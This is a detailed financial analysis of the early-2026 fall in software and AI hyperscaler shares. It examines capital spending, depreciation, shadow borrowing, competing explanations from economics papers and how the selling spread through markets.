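Capital spending reduces cash immediately but reduces profit later, through depreciation, the part of an asset's cost charged against each year's profit. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 but charged only $21.1 billion of depreciation, mostly on assets bought in earlier years. That charge had grown by 38% in a year, and Ashkenazi expected it to grow faster in 2026. The much bigger budgets of 2026 will reduce profits until the 2030s.

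The BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) linked the higher spending plans to fears of disappointing earnings at the hyperscalers. According to heise online, analysts had already cut their 2026 and 2027 operating margin forecasts for Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft expected its cloud gross margin to fall from 67% to about 65% in a single quarter. But Google Cloud's operating margin had risen from 17.5% to 30.1% in a year while Alphabet was investing heavily, which shows that fast sales growth can outpace depreciation, at least for a time.

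The following illustrative example, with round numbers close to the companies' plans, shows how fast sales would have to grow. Suppose the hyperscalers spend $650 billion in one year, 60% of it on equipment that lasts five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty. Alphabet splits its spending in about the same proportions. Suppose also that investors require a return of 10% a year, and that electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue.

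| Per year | Equipment lasts five years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation on $390 billion of equipment | $78 billion | $130 billion |
| Depreciation on $260 billion of buildings | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 10% return on $650 billion | $65 billion | $65 billion |
| Total to earn after running costs | $156 billion | $208 billion |
| Revenue needed | $260 billion | $347 billion |

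The last row is the total divided by 0.6, because only 60 cents of each dollar of revenue remain after running costs. The method is slightly too strict because it applies the 10% return to the full $650 billion every year, even after customers have paid back much of it. Applying the return only to the unpaid balance, as a mortgage lender would, lowers the two results to about $222 billion and $312 billion.

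Even at the lower figure, one year's capital expenditure would have to bring in more than the entire revenue of AWS and Google Cloud. Together they had sales of $53 billion in the last quarter of 2025, or $213 billion at a yearly rate, and much of that came from ordinary computing unrelated to AI. The next year's capital expenditure would need additional revenue of its own. In the five-year case, each dollar of capital expenditure has to produce about 40 cents of revenue a year, so Amazon's $200 billion would need $80 billion a year. AWS's yearly sales grew by about $21 billion in 2025.

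The companies can also earn back their spending outside cloud sales. Alphabet planned to give its cloud business just over half of its computing capacity for AI in 2026 and to use the rest for its own research and products, including search and advertising. Meta earns its money back through advertising. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said that improvements to its AI models had raised clicks on Facebook ads by 3.5% in the quarter. Some of the new equipment also replaces worn-out servers, which protects existing sales. These returns are real but hard for outsiders to measure, because no company reports how much it would have earned without the new chips.

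### How long a chip earns money

In the example, shortening the life of the equipment from five years to three adds $87 billion to the revenue needed. The equipment's lifespan was the most openly disputed assumption. Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six years, but its signed contracts ran for only two and a half years on average. On the company's call, Mark Moerdler of the research firm Bernstein asked how investors could be confident that the servers would bring in enough revenue over all six years.

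The assumed life of the equipment affects reported profit but not the cash already spent. Spreading $390 billion of equipment over six years costs $65 billion a year, while spreading it over three costs $130 billion. A company that assumes six years therefore reports $65 billion more profit in each of the first three. If the equipment is worthless after three years, the company must write off the remaining $195 billion at once. Fitzgerald quotes Google as giving servers and networking equipment a useful life of six years and data centres seven to forty, so Microsoft is not the only company making the optimistic assumption.

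Chips may keep working long after they stop being worth running. Amazon expected to deliver its Trainium4 chip from 2027 with six times the computing performance of Trainium3, which had only recently come into use. Microsoft said its new Maia 200 chip lowered the total cost of computing by over 30% compared with the newest hardware it already owned. When customers can buy the same computation more cheaply on newer machines, owners of older ones have to charge less. If the rent no longer covers the electricity, the chip isn't worth running, even if it still has value on the company's books.

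Hood replied to Moerdler that the average of two and a half years combined short contracts for office software with longer ones for Azure, and that customers had already committed to most of the GPUs' useful life. Some of the largest customers had bought all of it, so they bear the risk of the chips becoming outdated. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that Microsoft keeps improving its software so that older machines can run the latest models. Better software had raised the output of one of its biggest OpenAI workloads by 50%.

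Microsoft's long contracts reduced its risk from aging chips but added the risk that an AI laboratory would run short of money. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion of contracted future revenue, or roughly $280 billion. When Brent Thill of the investment bank Jefferies asked about that exposure, Hood called OpenAI a great partner and pointed to the other 55%, which had grown 28% and came from many kinds of customers. Her answer described the rest of the business fairly but left open whether OpenAI could pay.

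The dispute could not be settled in February 2026 because the large AI data centres were too new for anyone to know how long their chips would last. While computing capacity is scarce, customers will rent old chips as well as new ones. A three-year life becomes much more plausible if the shortage ends, which could happen because all the hyperscalers are building at once.

### Borrowing on and off the balance sheet

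A company whose capital expenditure takes all its operating cash has to borrow, sell new shares or run down its savings to spend more. The hyperscalers had begun borrowing heavily. They issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, mostly for terms of over five years, according to the BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Amazon raised no long-term debt in 2024 but $15.7 billion in 2025, nearly all of it in the last quarter. Edwards reported that Alphabet raised over $30 billion in the second week of February 2026 alone.

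The BIS found that spreads on credit default swaps rose for the hyperscalers, most of all for those with weaker credit ratings. These swaps work like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. The spread rises when lenders see more risk. The BIS attributed the increase to the amount of new debt and to uncertainty about whether the projects would pay off.

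The main problem with borrowing was that it magnifies shareholders' gains and losses, because lenders get paid first. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and its owners borrow $70 million of that. If its value drops by 20%, to $80 million, they still owe $70 million, and their own stake shrinks from $30 million to $10 million. Interest was a smaller problem. At an assumed rate of 5%, $100 billion of bonds costs $5 billion a year, which companies of this size can easily afford.

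The hyperscalers were far less indebted. Evercore's analysts noted that the group now held more debt than cash, but that its debt was still below the median for S&P 500 companies. Alphabet ended 2025 with $126.8 billion in cash and securities and $46.5 billion of long-term debt. Meta had $81.6 billion against $58.7 billion. Li told investors that Meta could pay for its 2026 plans from its own cash, but might eventually have more debt than cash.

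Some of the borrowing does not appear in these figures at all. The BIS described how a hyperscaler can get a data centre without buying it:

1. A group of investors sets up a separate company to build and own the data centre. The hyperscaler usually takes a minority stake.
2. The new company borrows most of the money from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions.
3. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or promises to buy computing capacity for years, and may guarantee some of the payments.
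4. The new company uses the rent to repay its lenders.

Most of the debt then appears on the separate company's balance sheet instead of the hyperscaler's. The hyperscaler pays rent over many years instead of a large sum at the start, so its free cash flow looks healthier in the meantime. The BIS called this "shadow borrowing" because a long-term commitment to pay rent is economically much like a debt.

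For example, Fitzgerald reported that Meta owned 20% of two data-centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that were together expected to cost $41 billion. Meta's share is about $8 billion, and it will start paying rent in 2028 and 2029. Building both alone would have used about a third of its 2026 capital expenditure budget. Shareholders who looked only at that budget would have missed most of the cost.

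These arrangements move some of the risk to the lenders, but part of it can come back. The separate company may have to renew its loans when credit is expensive, or private credit funds may stop lending when markets fall. Banks that provide these companies with credit lines would be affected too. If the hyperscaler has guaranteed the debt, it may have to pay just when AI revenue is disappointing and its own shares are falling. The BIS presented these as possible channels for a future shock and did not claim that any of them was already operating.

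### The case for spending more

The companies replied that they had too little capacity. GeekWire reported that Jassy told analysts Amazon was "monetizing capacity as fast as we can install it" and denied that the plan was a "quixotic top-line grab", or a chase after sales for their own sake. He also said that AWS would be growing even faster if it had more data centres, according to GeekWire's other article on the results. Some of the new money was for ordinary cloud computing, which was also growing faster than Amazon had expected.

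Microsoft and Alphabet reported the same shortage. Google Cloud's backlog of signed orders had more than doubled in a year, to $240 billion. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, expected to be short of computing capacity throughout 2026. When an analyst asked what kept the executives up at night, Pichai said it was capacity, with the limits on power, land and supplies.

On this view, underinvesting was the larger risk. A cloud company that turns customers away may lose them to a competitor for many years, because moving large systems between clouds is slow and expensive. A company that builds too much can use the spare capacity as its existing business grows, and order less the following year. Advisor Perspectives argued similarly in August that capital spending goes in cycles, and that the hyperscalers should be able to cut back as new data centres open and start bringing in revenue.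 The argument is stronger for buildings than for chips, which lose value while they sit unused.

The shortage was good evidence of demand for the capacity already installed, but weaker evidence of demand for the capacity still on order. Pichai explained that supply in 2026 depended on Alphabet's spending in earlier years, so much of the 2026 budget would serve customers in 2027 and afterwards. By then competitors' data centres would be open too, and prices might be lower. Some of the demand also came from AI laboratories that were spending investors' money. Analysts at the research firm MoffettNathanson, quoted by Reuters, believed that Amazon would not spend $200 billion without signs of demand, but warned that "the margin of error is shrinking".

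Investors' unease, which also showed up in Bank of America's February survey of fund managers, continued into July. Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% on 23 July, their worst day in over a year. The company's cloud revenue had risen by 82%, far more than analysts had forecast, which confirmed the demand that Pichai had described in February. But Alphabet had also raised its capital expenditure plan to as much as $205 billion, and its quarterly free cash flow had turned negative for the first time since it went public in 2004.

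## Whether the two fears contradict each other

Vivek Arya, who follows chipmakers at Bank of America, objected on 3 February that investors were acting on two incompatible fears. They seemed to believe both that AI spending would earn too little to continue and that AI would make existing software obsolete. "Both outcomes cannot occur at once," his team wrote in a note reported in *The tech stock free fall doesn’t make any sense, BofA says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Julia Wang, Nomura's investment chief, later made the same objection to the February selling, and PYMNTS quoted her as saying that the two worries "can't be true at the same time".

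Those who see a contradiction argue that AI can ruin existing companies only if customers prefer it to what they buy now. If demand is that strong, the companies building AI infrastructure will earn good returns. By this reasoning, an investor who sells Salesforce because of AI should be buying Amazon.

The second step is the doubtful one, though it is more convincing for some companies than for others. Arya was defending chipmakers, and AI that replaces software has to run on chips. Hyperscalers are more exposed because they pay for the chips. They could build too many data centres, or rent them out too cheaply, even if everybody uses AI.

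### Two possible futures, then three

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the first, AI works and the builders, the companies paying for its infrastructure, profit. Shares in builders are worth $150, and shares in incumbents, the existing companies that AI threatens, are worth $60. In the second, AI disappoints and incumbents survive, so their shares are worth $120 and builders' shares are worth $80. Each share's price today is the average of its two values, weighted by the odds that investors give each future.

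If AI has an even chance of working, incumbents trade at $90 and builders at $115. Each price is well below what the shares would be worth in that group's better future, so an investor can consistently worry about both groups. But if the chance that AI works rises to 60%, incumbents fall to $84 and builders rise to $122, while a drop to 40% raises incumbents and lowers builders. No change in the odds can lower both prices, so Wang's objection holds as long as these are the only two futures.

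The two fears don't contradict each other if AI could work while competition passes the gains to users. In that case, incumbents would lose their customers, but the companies building AI would earn no more than if it had disappointed.

| Future | Incumbents | Builders | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI works and builders profit | $60 | $150 | 45% | 30% |
| AI disappoints and incumbents survive | $120 | $80 | 45% | 30% |
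| AI works but users get the gains | $60 | $80 | 10% | 40% |

With these odds, incumbents fall from $87 to $78 and builders from $111.50 to $101. Both groups lose about a tenth of their value even though investors have raised the total odds that AI works, with or without profits for builders, from 55% to 70%.

In this example, however, it takes a large change in odds to produce a modest fall. Software shares had dropped almost 30% since October. To produce a fall that large, investors would have to be almost certain that AI won't disappoint. Either incumbents have more to lose than the example assumes, or investors also changed their minds about something else.

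Investors may simply have started out too optimistic, as Jim Reid's remark about October 2025, reported by Pringle, suggests. In the example, if almost every tech company wins, builders are worth $150 and incumbents keep their $120. Suppose investors give this future odds of 30%, with 30% each for "AI works and builders profit" and "AI disappoints", and 10% for gains going to users. If they then cut the odds that everyone wins to 10% and raise each of the other two 30% futures to 40%, incumbents fall from $96 to $90 and builders from $122 to $115.

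Bank of America's European strategists found similar optimism in analysts' profit forecasts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Doubts around the AI revolution are emerging,’ BofA says*). Analysts expected earnings per share worldwide to grow by 17% a year for five years, although profit margins were already at record highs. The strategists thought this was possible only if AI earned large profits for technology companies without taking any from other businesses. The simplest explanation for both groups falling together is probably that investors corrected that belief, which they could have done without learning anything new about competition between AI companies.

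### Who keeps the gains

Two months before the sell-off, Howard Marks, a founder of the investment firm Oaktree, asked in *Is It a Bubble?* (2025) whether one or two AI companies would be able to charge high prices or whether many would compete until AI became a commodity. He also doubted that companies using AI would keep what they saved on wages. If their competitors save as much, they may all cut prices, passing the gains to customers.

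Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to push the price of using an AI model down to the cost of running it. They base this on the Bertrand paradox, a result in economics in which companies selling identical products undercut each other until the price covers only the cost of producing one more unit. That leaves nothing to pay for training the model or building data centres. AI models come close to meeting the paradox's conditions, because at least three companies make models of similar quality at similar cost, and customers can switch between them easily.

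Their estimate of what this means for investors is too gloomy. They calculate that at a net profit margin of 5%, recovering $4–8 trillion of investment in five years would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year, up to a quarter of the world economy. But net profit is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which already accounts for the cost of the equipment. A company with a steady 5% net margin is therefore recovering the cost of its data centres, though perhaps with a poor return.

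The argument also applies more to AI laboratories than to hyperscalers. Narayanan and Kapur studied six industries that needed huge investments and found that two escaped thin profits. These were advanced chipmaking, where TSMC has little competition, and cloud computing, where long contracts, fees for moving data out and specialised services make it hard for customers to leave. If competition makes AI models cheap, people may use them so much more that Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out more computing power.

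Cloud companies can still compete away their profits, and in early 2026 the evidence on prices was mixed. *Now Top Investors Are Doubting the AI Revolution* (Celarier, 2026) quotes Jeff Currie of the investment firm Carlyle, who said that the industry had aimed in 2024 to rent out advanced AI chips for at least $4 an hour but was now getting about $2. Yet the hyperscalers reported that they could not meet demand. Chips get cheaper to rent as they age, so a falling price does not by itself mean there are too many of them.

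Narayanan and Kapur expect the laboratories to escape the commodity trap by selling finished products, and eventually "digital workers", instead of access to models. Many of those products would compete with business software. If the plan succeeds, established software companies will lose business and AI companies will profit, as Wang's objection assumes.

Innovators have usually kept little of the value of their inventions. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that they captured about 2.2% of the total benefit from innovation in American business between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). They kept about 7% in the first year, and the extra profit then shrank by a fifth each year as competitors copied them or patents expired. The 2.2% figure is an average across very different industries, and drug companies with strong patents can keep a large part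 of the benefit.

Nordhaus used the estimate to explain the internet bubble. Between 1995 and 2000, technology companies gained close to $6 trillion in market value. That gain would have been reasonable if they could keep 90% of the benefits of faster innovation, but at the share companies had kept historically, the benefits were worth only $400 billion to them. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, compares investors to an alchemist who learns to make gold and then finds that gold has become cheap.

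### Railways, fibre and shale

Railways and the early internet both changed the economy, and many of their investors lost money. Narayanan and Kapur cite an estimate that American railways returned 15% a year up to 1860, including indirect benefits. As the network grew, capacity caught up with demand, competition reduced profits and many railway companies went bankrupt.

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than customers needed. Prices collapsed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared. Internet companies then built profitable businesses on the remaining fibre, using cheap capacity that other companies' shareholders had paid for. Some of those internet companies were the hyperscalers that were building infrastructure themselves in 2026.

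Currie's comparison was with American shale oil. At the peak of that boom, the energy industry's capital expenditure reached 110–120% of its cash flow. The drilling worked so well that it contributed to a glut. The fall in oil prices wiped out $2.6 trillion of shareholders' money but gave drivers and airlines cheaper fuel.

Any one of these cases shows that a technology's success doesn't guarantee profits for its builders. It is harder to judge how often such cases occur, because people who warn of bubbles tend to choose booms that ended badly. Narayanan and Kapur's colleague Mihir Kshirsagar also blames regulation more than competition for the low profits of railway, electricity and telecommunications companies.

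Shareholders did better in the 1920s, when electricity and cars were spreading. Jovanovic (2000) calculated in *Technology and the Stock Market* that companies that joined the American stock market in that decade were together worth nearly $1.5 trillion by 1998, far more than those from any earlier decade. Investors who owned a broad selection of them and held on through the 1929 crash eventually did well.

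### Costs now, revenue later

Timing can also reconcile the fears. AI might take software companies' customers in the 2030s, after the chips bought in 2026 have worn out. Software shares would fall immediately, because most of their value depends on profits expected many years away. Amazon's shares would also fall, because the AI revenue would arrive too late to pay for the equipment bought in 2026.

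But a delay alone does not explain why both groups fell at once. Incumbents benefit if AI takes longer, because they have more years to earn their usual profits. News of a delay should therefore have raised software shares and lowered Amazon's.

The rise in spending fills this gap. In the example with two futures, builders were worth $150 if AI worked and $80 if it disappointed. Suppose they announce extra spending that adds no revenue and lowers both values by $15. If the odds that AI works also rise from 50% to 60%, incumbents fall from $90 to $84 and builders from $115 to $107. Wang's objection fails even without a third future, because it assumes that only the odds have changed.

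Competition could easily make the extra spending fruitless. If every cloud company doubles its budget to keep up with the others, they may end up with the same market shares and higher costs. The dates fit this explanation too, since shares in Microsoft and Amazon fell after the companies announced their spending plans, while shares in software companies and brokers fell after new AI products were released.

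Spending on AI can hurt software companies even if the AI is useless. Fortune (2026) reported in August that software vendors were competing with AI infrastructure for the same corporate budgets. Some of IBM's customers had postponed buying software to secure AI equipment before an expected price rise. IBM lost those sales, or at least had them delayed, whether or not the equipment ever earned back its cost. This undermines the other step in Wang's reasoning, that AI has to work well before it can damage existing companies.

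### Profits outside the listed builders

AI could also be very profitable for companies other than the hyperscalers. In February 2026, the most obvious candidates were OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares the public could not buy.

Jovanovic argues that new technology often lowers the stock market at first because investors sell shares in established companies that they expect to struggle to adapt. The companies that will replace them are small and private, or do not exist yet, so their growing value does not appear in any index. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) uses this idea to explain the crash of the early 1970s. The American stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974, soon after Intel developed its first microprocessors. Microsoft, one of the eventual winners, did not go public until 1986.

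Jovanovic disputes the common view that the 1973 oil shock caused the crash. He argues that shares in companies that used a lot of oil fell no further than others, while the sectors that relied most on information technology fell furthest. Still, it is somewhat hard to believe that investors in 1973 foresaw the personal computer well enough to halve the value of the market.

The theory fits the 2026 fall in software shares better than the fall in Amazon and Microsoft shares, because the hyperscalers owned stakes in the AI laboratories. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that Amazon had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. If investors expected the laboratories to take much of the software industry's profits, these stakes should have become more valuable, although they were small compared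 with the rest of each company's business.

The laboratories were also far from profitable. OpenAI expected to use up $218 billion of cash between 2026 and 2029, and Anthropic did not expect to generate cash until 2028, according to Trendlyne's *Someone has to be wrong about AI* (2026). Their revenue was growing, but investors could not yet know whether any of it would become profit.

Chipmakers were already making large profits, but their shares did not move together. TSMC and Samsung had risen since the start of the year, while Nvidia had fallen. *The Stock Market Has No Idea What's Coming* (Romero, 2026) noted that Nvidia's competitor AMD had plunged 17%. Investors may have expected manufacturers and memory makers to benefit more than chip designers, but they were not simply moving money from companies that buy chips to companies that sell them.

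### Different investors, or the same investors demanding more

Different people can make the "two conflicting trades" that Romero described. A fund manager who believes in AI can sell Salesforce on the same day that a sceptic sells Amazon. Wang, by contrast, spoke of investors as if they all held one opinion.

The believer should sell Salesforce and buy Amazon, and the sceptic should do the opposite, so their trades would offset each other. Their disagreement lowers both share prices only if at least some of the sellers put their money elsewhere. Lichtenberg reported that investors were doing this, moving into mining, utilities and chemicals.

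An investor who cannot tell whether AI will ruin Salesforce or disappoint Amazon may reasonably demand a higher return for owning either, which raises the discount rate and lowers both prices. Lichtenberg made this argument in reply to Arya, writing that investors "discount future cash flows, not conceptual coherence".

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, built a mathematical model of how a new technology could have this effect. While few companies use a technology, its failure would hurt only those few, and investors can reduce the risk by owning shares in many others. Once the whole economy is likely to adopt it, investors can no longer avoid the risk this way. They require higher returns from all companies, so shares fall in both the new industry and the old ones. The new industry's shares fall further because it depends more on the technology.

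As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi point out that American shares fell before and during 1857, the year they think large-scale adoption of the railways became certain. Railway shares fell the most. Internet-era technology shares and older companies' shares also both reached their low in 2002.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a flaw in the model. Its boom and crash depend on the assumption that the technology can be adopted only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the expected outcome from permanent rejection to immediate adoption, so risk jumps. When they allowed adoption at any time, risk built up gradually and, with the original settings, the new industry's shares rose until adoption.

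They also looked for the pattern the theory predicts, in which prices fall while profits improve. In the dotcom crash, profits and prices both fell. During the AI boom, both rose from October 2022 to December 2025.

Their data stop just before the sell-off. Microsoft's shares fell in January even though its earnings rose. That looks more like what Pástor and Veronesi predicted, but the company's spending and cloud growth gave investors other reasons to sell.

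A general rise in the discount rate fits February poorly. If investors had been demanding higher returns from every company, utilities should have fallen too, but they rose that month. In Gong's COBOL study, the vendors also lost more than their customers. The relative size of the falls doesn't fit either, since software shares had dropped much further than Alphabet's. Investors may have demanded higher returns specifically from companies exposed to AI, but they still had to decide which ones those were.

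### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) gives a reason why fear of AI should make AI shares more attractive. People whose jobs AI might replace can buy shares in the companies that would benefit. If they lose their jobs to AI, the gain on the shares makes up for part of the lost wages. AI agents wrote most of the paper from a specification by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve.

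The "singularity" in the model is a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves ordinary households' share, leaving them 25% poorer. Dividends from AI companies more than triple. Extra money matters most to households when they are poor, so they will pay more today for shares that would pay out after a singularity. They cannot buy the privately owned part of the AI industry, so they bid up the listed part.

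The model gives the following ratios of share price to yearly dividend, assuming that the singularity does not cause human extinction.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 times |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 times |

In the model, AI shares rise much faster than others when households think a singularity is more likely. The other shares also rise, because those companies' dividends grow by 20% in a singularity. The model therefore doesn't include anything like a software company that AI ruins. Shares in such a company would pay least when households most needed the money, so by the same logic, growing fear of disruption should lower their price while raising the price of AI shares.

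Some evidence supports the insurance theory. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by their "AI beta", a measure of how strongly their shares have moved with AI-related shares in recent weeks. Companies with high AI betas earned higher returns than those with low ones, and the difference was greater around the release of major AI models. The insurance theory predicts this pattern if a high beta identifies companies that benefit from AI, but the pattern would also appear if investors were simply raising their profit forecasts after each release.

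Amazon and Microsoft shares fell in February 2026, contrary to this pattern. AI shares work as insurance only if the listed companies receive enough of the gains, and Chen's model fixes in advance how much they receive. If investors began to think that the gains would go to users or private laboratories instead, AI shares became worse insurance, and their price could fall even while people became more afraid of losing their jobs.

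### What would tell the explanations apart

Looking at which stocks rose and which fell helps narrow down what investors feared. Taboga compared the releases of two Chinese AI models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each model nearly matched the best American ones, and the S&P 500 lost 1.5% both times, but investors sold shares in different companies.

DeepSeek R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens (roughly, pieces of words), compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips. Nvidia fell 17%, while Amazon and Meta rose slightly. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million, about half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it used many tokens per task. This time Nvidia fell only 4.6%, while the Chinese laboratories Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have large businesses elsewhere,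 each lost less than 1.5%.

Taboga concludes that cheap, freely available models shift profits within the AI industry without destroying them. Use of paid American models kept growing after DeepSeek's release, and demand for AI chips did not decline. Share prices are weaker evidence, because both releases coincided with company earnings reports, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

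The February 2026 falls are harder to interpret because software companies and hyperscalers would both lose value under several of the explanations. Later business results should distinguish better between those explanations.

| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Competition passes the gains to users | AI use grows quickly while cloud companies' profit margins shrink |
| Revenue arrives later than the costs | Cash flow is weak at first, then recovers without large cuts in spending |
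| Laboratories or chipmakers keep the gains | Their profits grow while returns at the hyperscalers stay low |
| Investors had expected everyone to win | Some companies in each group recover and others keep falling |
| Investors demanded higher returns | Prices recover as uncertainty fades, with little change in profit forecasts |

Cloud profit margins are especially useful because sales can rise in both a profitable boom and a price war. Google Cloud's margin was still rising at the end of 2025, so competition had not passed the gains to users by then. But most of the data centres in the 2026 budgets had not opened yet, and a price war would be most likely once they had.

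## How the selling spread, and whether it formed a loop

In February 2026, many investors acted on their worries about both software companies and data-centre budgets within the same two weeks, then went on to sell shares in brokers, asset managers and lenders. Investors can hold such worries for months without selling, but the state of their portfolios beforehand helps explain the timing. Whether the selling was also a true "doom loop" depends on how strongly falling prices led to further falls.

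Suppose each fall in a share's price causes a further fall g times as large. If g is 0, there is no loop, however bad the original news. If g is between 0 and 1, an initial drop of 5% grows to 5% × (1 + g + g² + …), which equals 5%/(1 − g). The total fall is 10% if g is 0.5 and 25% if g is 0.8. If g reaches 1, the falls never die out.

Selling did form a loop in the silver market in late January, when the price dropped almost 30% in a day. The BIS traced part of the drop to exchange-traded funds that use borrowed money. A fund that promises twice silver's daily return holds $200 of silver for every $100 of its investors' money. If silver falls by 10%, the holding shrinks to $180 and the investors' money to $80, so the fund has to sell $20 of silver to bring the holding back to twice the investors' money. That sale lowers the price again. Exchanges also demanded bigger deposits from traders,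 and those who could not pay probably had to sell too.

These links are easy to check because they follow from the rules of the funds and exchanges. Most of the links proposed for AI shares depend on how investors, lenders or employers choose to react.

### Little cash and many short sellers

Fund managers began 2026 almost fully invested. In Bank of America's January survey, they held a record low of 3.2% of their portfolios in cash, and nearly half had no protection against a fall in the market, according to Deep News' *Energy, Staples, and US Treasuries Lead 2026 Gains* (2026). Managers with so little cash have to sell something else to buy falling software shares, and those without protection, such as options that pay out when shares drop, have to sell shares to reduce risk.

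Borrowed money also linked shares to other markets. On 12 February, the S&P 500 lost 1.6%, gold more than 3% and silver 11%. Deep News reported that the fall in shares set off automated selling of metals and that some investors sold commodities to raise cash. James Athey of the fund manager Marlborough warned that "selling in one asset could force selling in others".

Hedge funds were betting directly on a fall by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Chessum (2026), in *Short Interest Increases as Software Stocks Reprice*, tracked the share of the North American software industry's market value that was on loan, a common measure of short selling. This share rose from just over 0.6% in the summer of 2025 to 0.85% at the end of December and 1.2% on 20 January. Short selling had roughly doubled before Microsoft's results and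 Anthropic's legal plug-in, so February's falls did not start the increase.

Falling share prices encouraged more selling. Goldman Sachs, which lends shares and money to hedge funds, saw them sell short about twice as much as they bought between 30 January and 5 February. Short selling of individual shares reached its highest level since 2016, according to Stocktwits' *AI Fear Trade?*. Fortune (2026) reported that software made up 4.2% of hedge funds' net exposure, down from 7% at the start of the year and a peak of 17.7%.

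In CNBC's *Hedge Funds Made $24 Billion Shorting Software Stocks So Far In 2026* (2026), sources at two large funds said that hedge funds look for shares already dropping amid indiscriminate selling and add to their short positions there. This is direct testimony that falling prices brought in new sellers, so g was above zero.

Short sellers probably caused little of the decline. By early February they had made $24 billion, or 2.4% of the $1 trillion that software companies had lost, so their positions covered only a small part of the industry. Short sellers trade a lot, and prices depend on who is trading rather than on who owns the most shares. But most of the decline required ordinary shareholders to sell, or to refuse to buy at the old price.

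### Selling by category and by past performance

MSCI's *Markets in Focus* (2026) examined why American shares did 10% worse than the rest of the world's in the first two months of 2026. Four industry groups accounted for 85% of the gap. Three were technology groups, including software and semiconductors, and the fourth was financial services.

MSCI then split software's contribution into an allocation effect, which measures the harm from owning more of a weak industry, and a selection effect, which measures the harm from owning worse companies within it. Suppose software makes up 10% of the American index and 2% of the foreign one, and that software shares fall 20% everywhere while the foreign index gains 8%. The American index's extra eight percentage points of software would lower its return relative to the foreign index by 8% × 28%, or about 2.2 percentage points, all from allocation.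 If American software shares fell 25% while foreign ones still fell 20%, selection would lower it by a further 10% × 5%, or half a point.

Most of software's drag came from allocation, and little came from selection. MSCI concluded that investors had repriced the whole industry without distinguishing between companies. But the small selection effect shows only that American and foreign software, each taken as a group, fell by similar amounts. Individual companies could still have fared very differently, and Chessum put the falls at many leading software companies at 20% to 40%. Gong's COBOL study compared individual companies, so it is better evidence that investors sold by category.

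MSCI also studied factors, which are traits that many shares have in common, such as fast growth. A factor's return is the gain on shares that score high on the trait compared with those that score low. MSCI averaged the returns on three factors linked to earnings: growth, profitability and analysts' sentiment. Over two months, the average fell faster in the United States than at any time since MSCI's data began in 1995, including the dotcom crash and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Emerging markets did not show the same pattern.

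Momentum rose at the same time. A momentum strategy buys shares that have done well over the past several months and shorts those that have done badly. American software had been falling since October, so by the end of January it scored low on momentum but still scored well on several growth measures. Traders who followed the strategy therefore had a reason to sell software while analysts raised their short-term forecasts for its earnings throughout February.

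Like short selling, momentum trading can make a fall in prices lead to more falls. MSCI's data can't show how much this happened, because the strategy would have made the same profit if other investors had done all the selling. The rising forecasts are also limited evidence about the disruption fear, which mostly concerned profits in the 2030s, but they do show that current business results were not driving prices down.

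### Both fears in one share

A fund manager who wanted to own less software and another who wanted to own less AI spending would both have sold Microsoft. The two fears also affect different parts of its value. The share in the earlier example was worth $125, with $5 of yearly cash, a 9% discount rate and 5% growth. If higher spending permanently cuts the cash by 8%, to $4.60, the price falls to $115. If fear of AI then lowers the growth forecast to 4.6%, the price falls to about $105. Together, these two fairly small changes lower the price by 16%, about as much as Microsoft's fell.

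Microsoft's actual loss can be roughly divided between the two fears by date. About $357 billion of the $580 billion decline came on 29 January and mainly reflected the payback fear. The company lost the other $220 billion or so over the next two weeks, while investors were selling software stocks generally. Some of that later loss must also reflect the payback fear, because Alphabet and Amazon announced their own budgets in those weeks.

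Short interest in Microsoft also rose about 20% in a week in early February, according to *Software Stocks Log Sixth Straight Drop as Shorts Pile In* (Particle.news, 2026), though this is an automated news summary and so a weak source. *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) reported that Microsoft was among the shares under pressure on 23 February after Anthropic promoted new features of Claude Code.

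Microsoft is also a test of Julia Wang's view that the two fears can't both be true. If investors had only changed their minds about whether AI would succeed, Microsoft's losses as a software company should have come with gains as a builder. In the earlier example with two futures, a company that is half incumbent and half builder is worth $102.50 when AI has an even chance of working, and $103 when the chance rises to 60%. A 16% fall needs another cause, such as higher costs or less optimism about both businesses.

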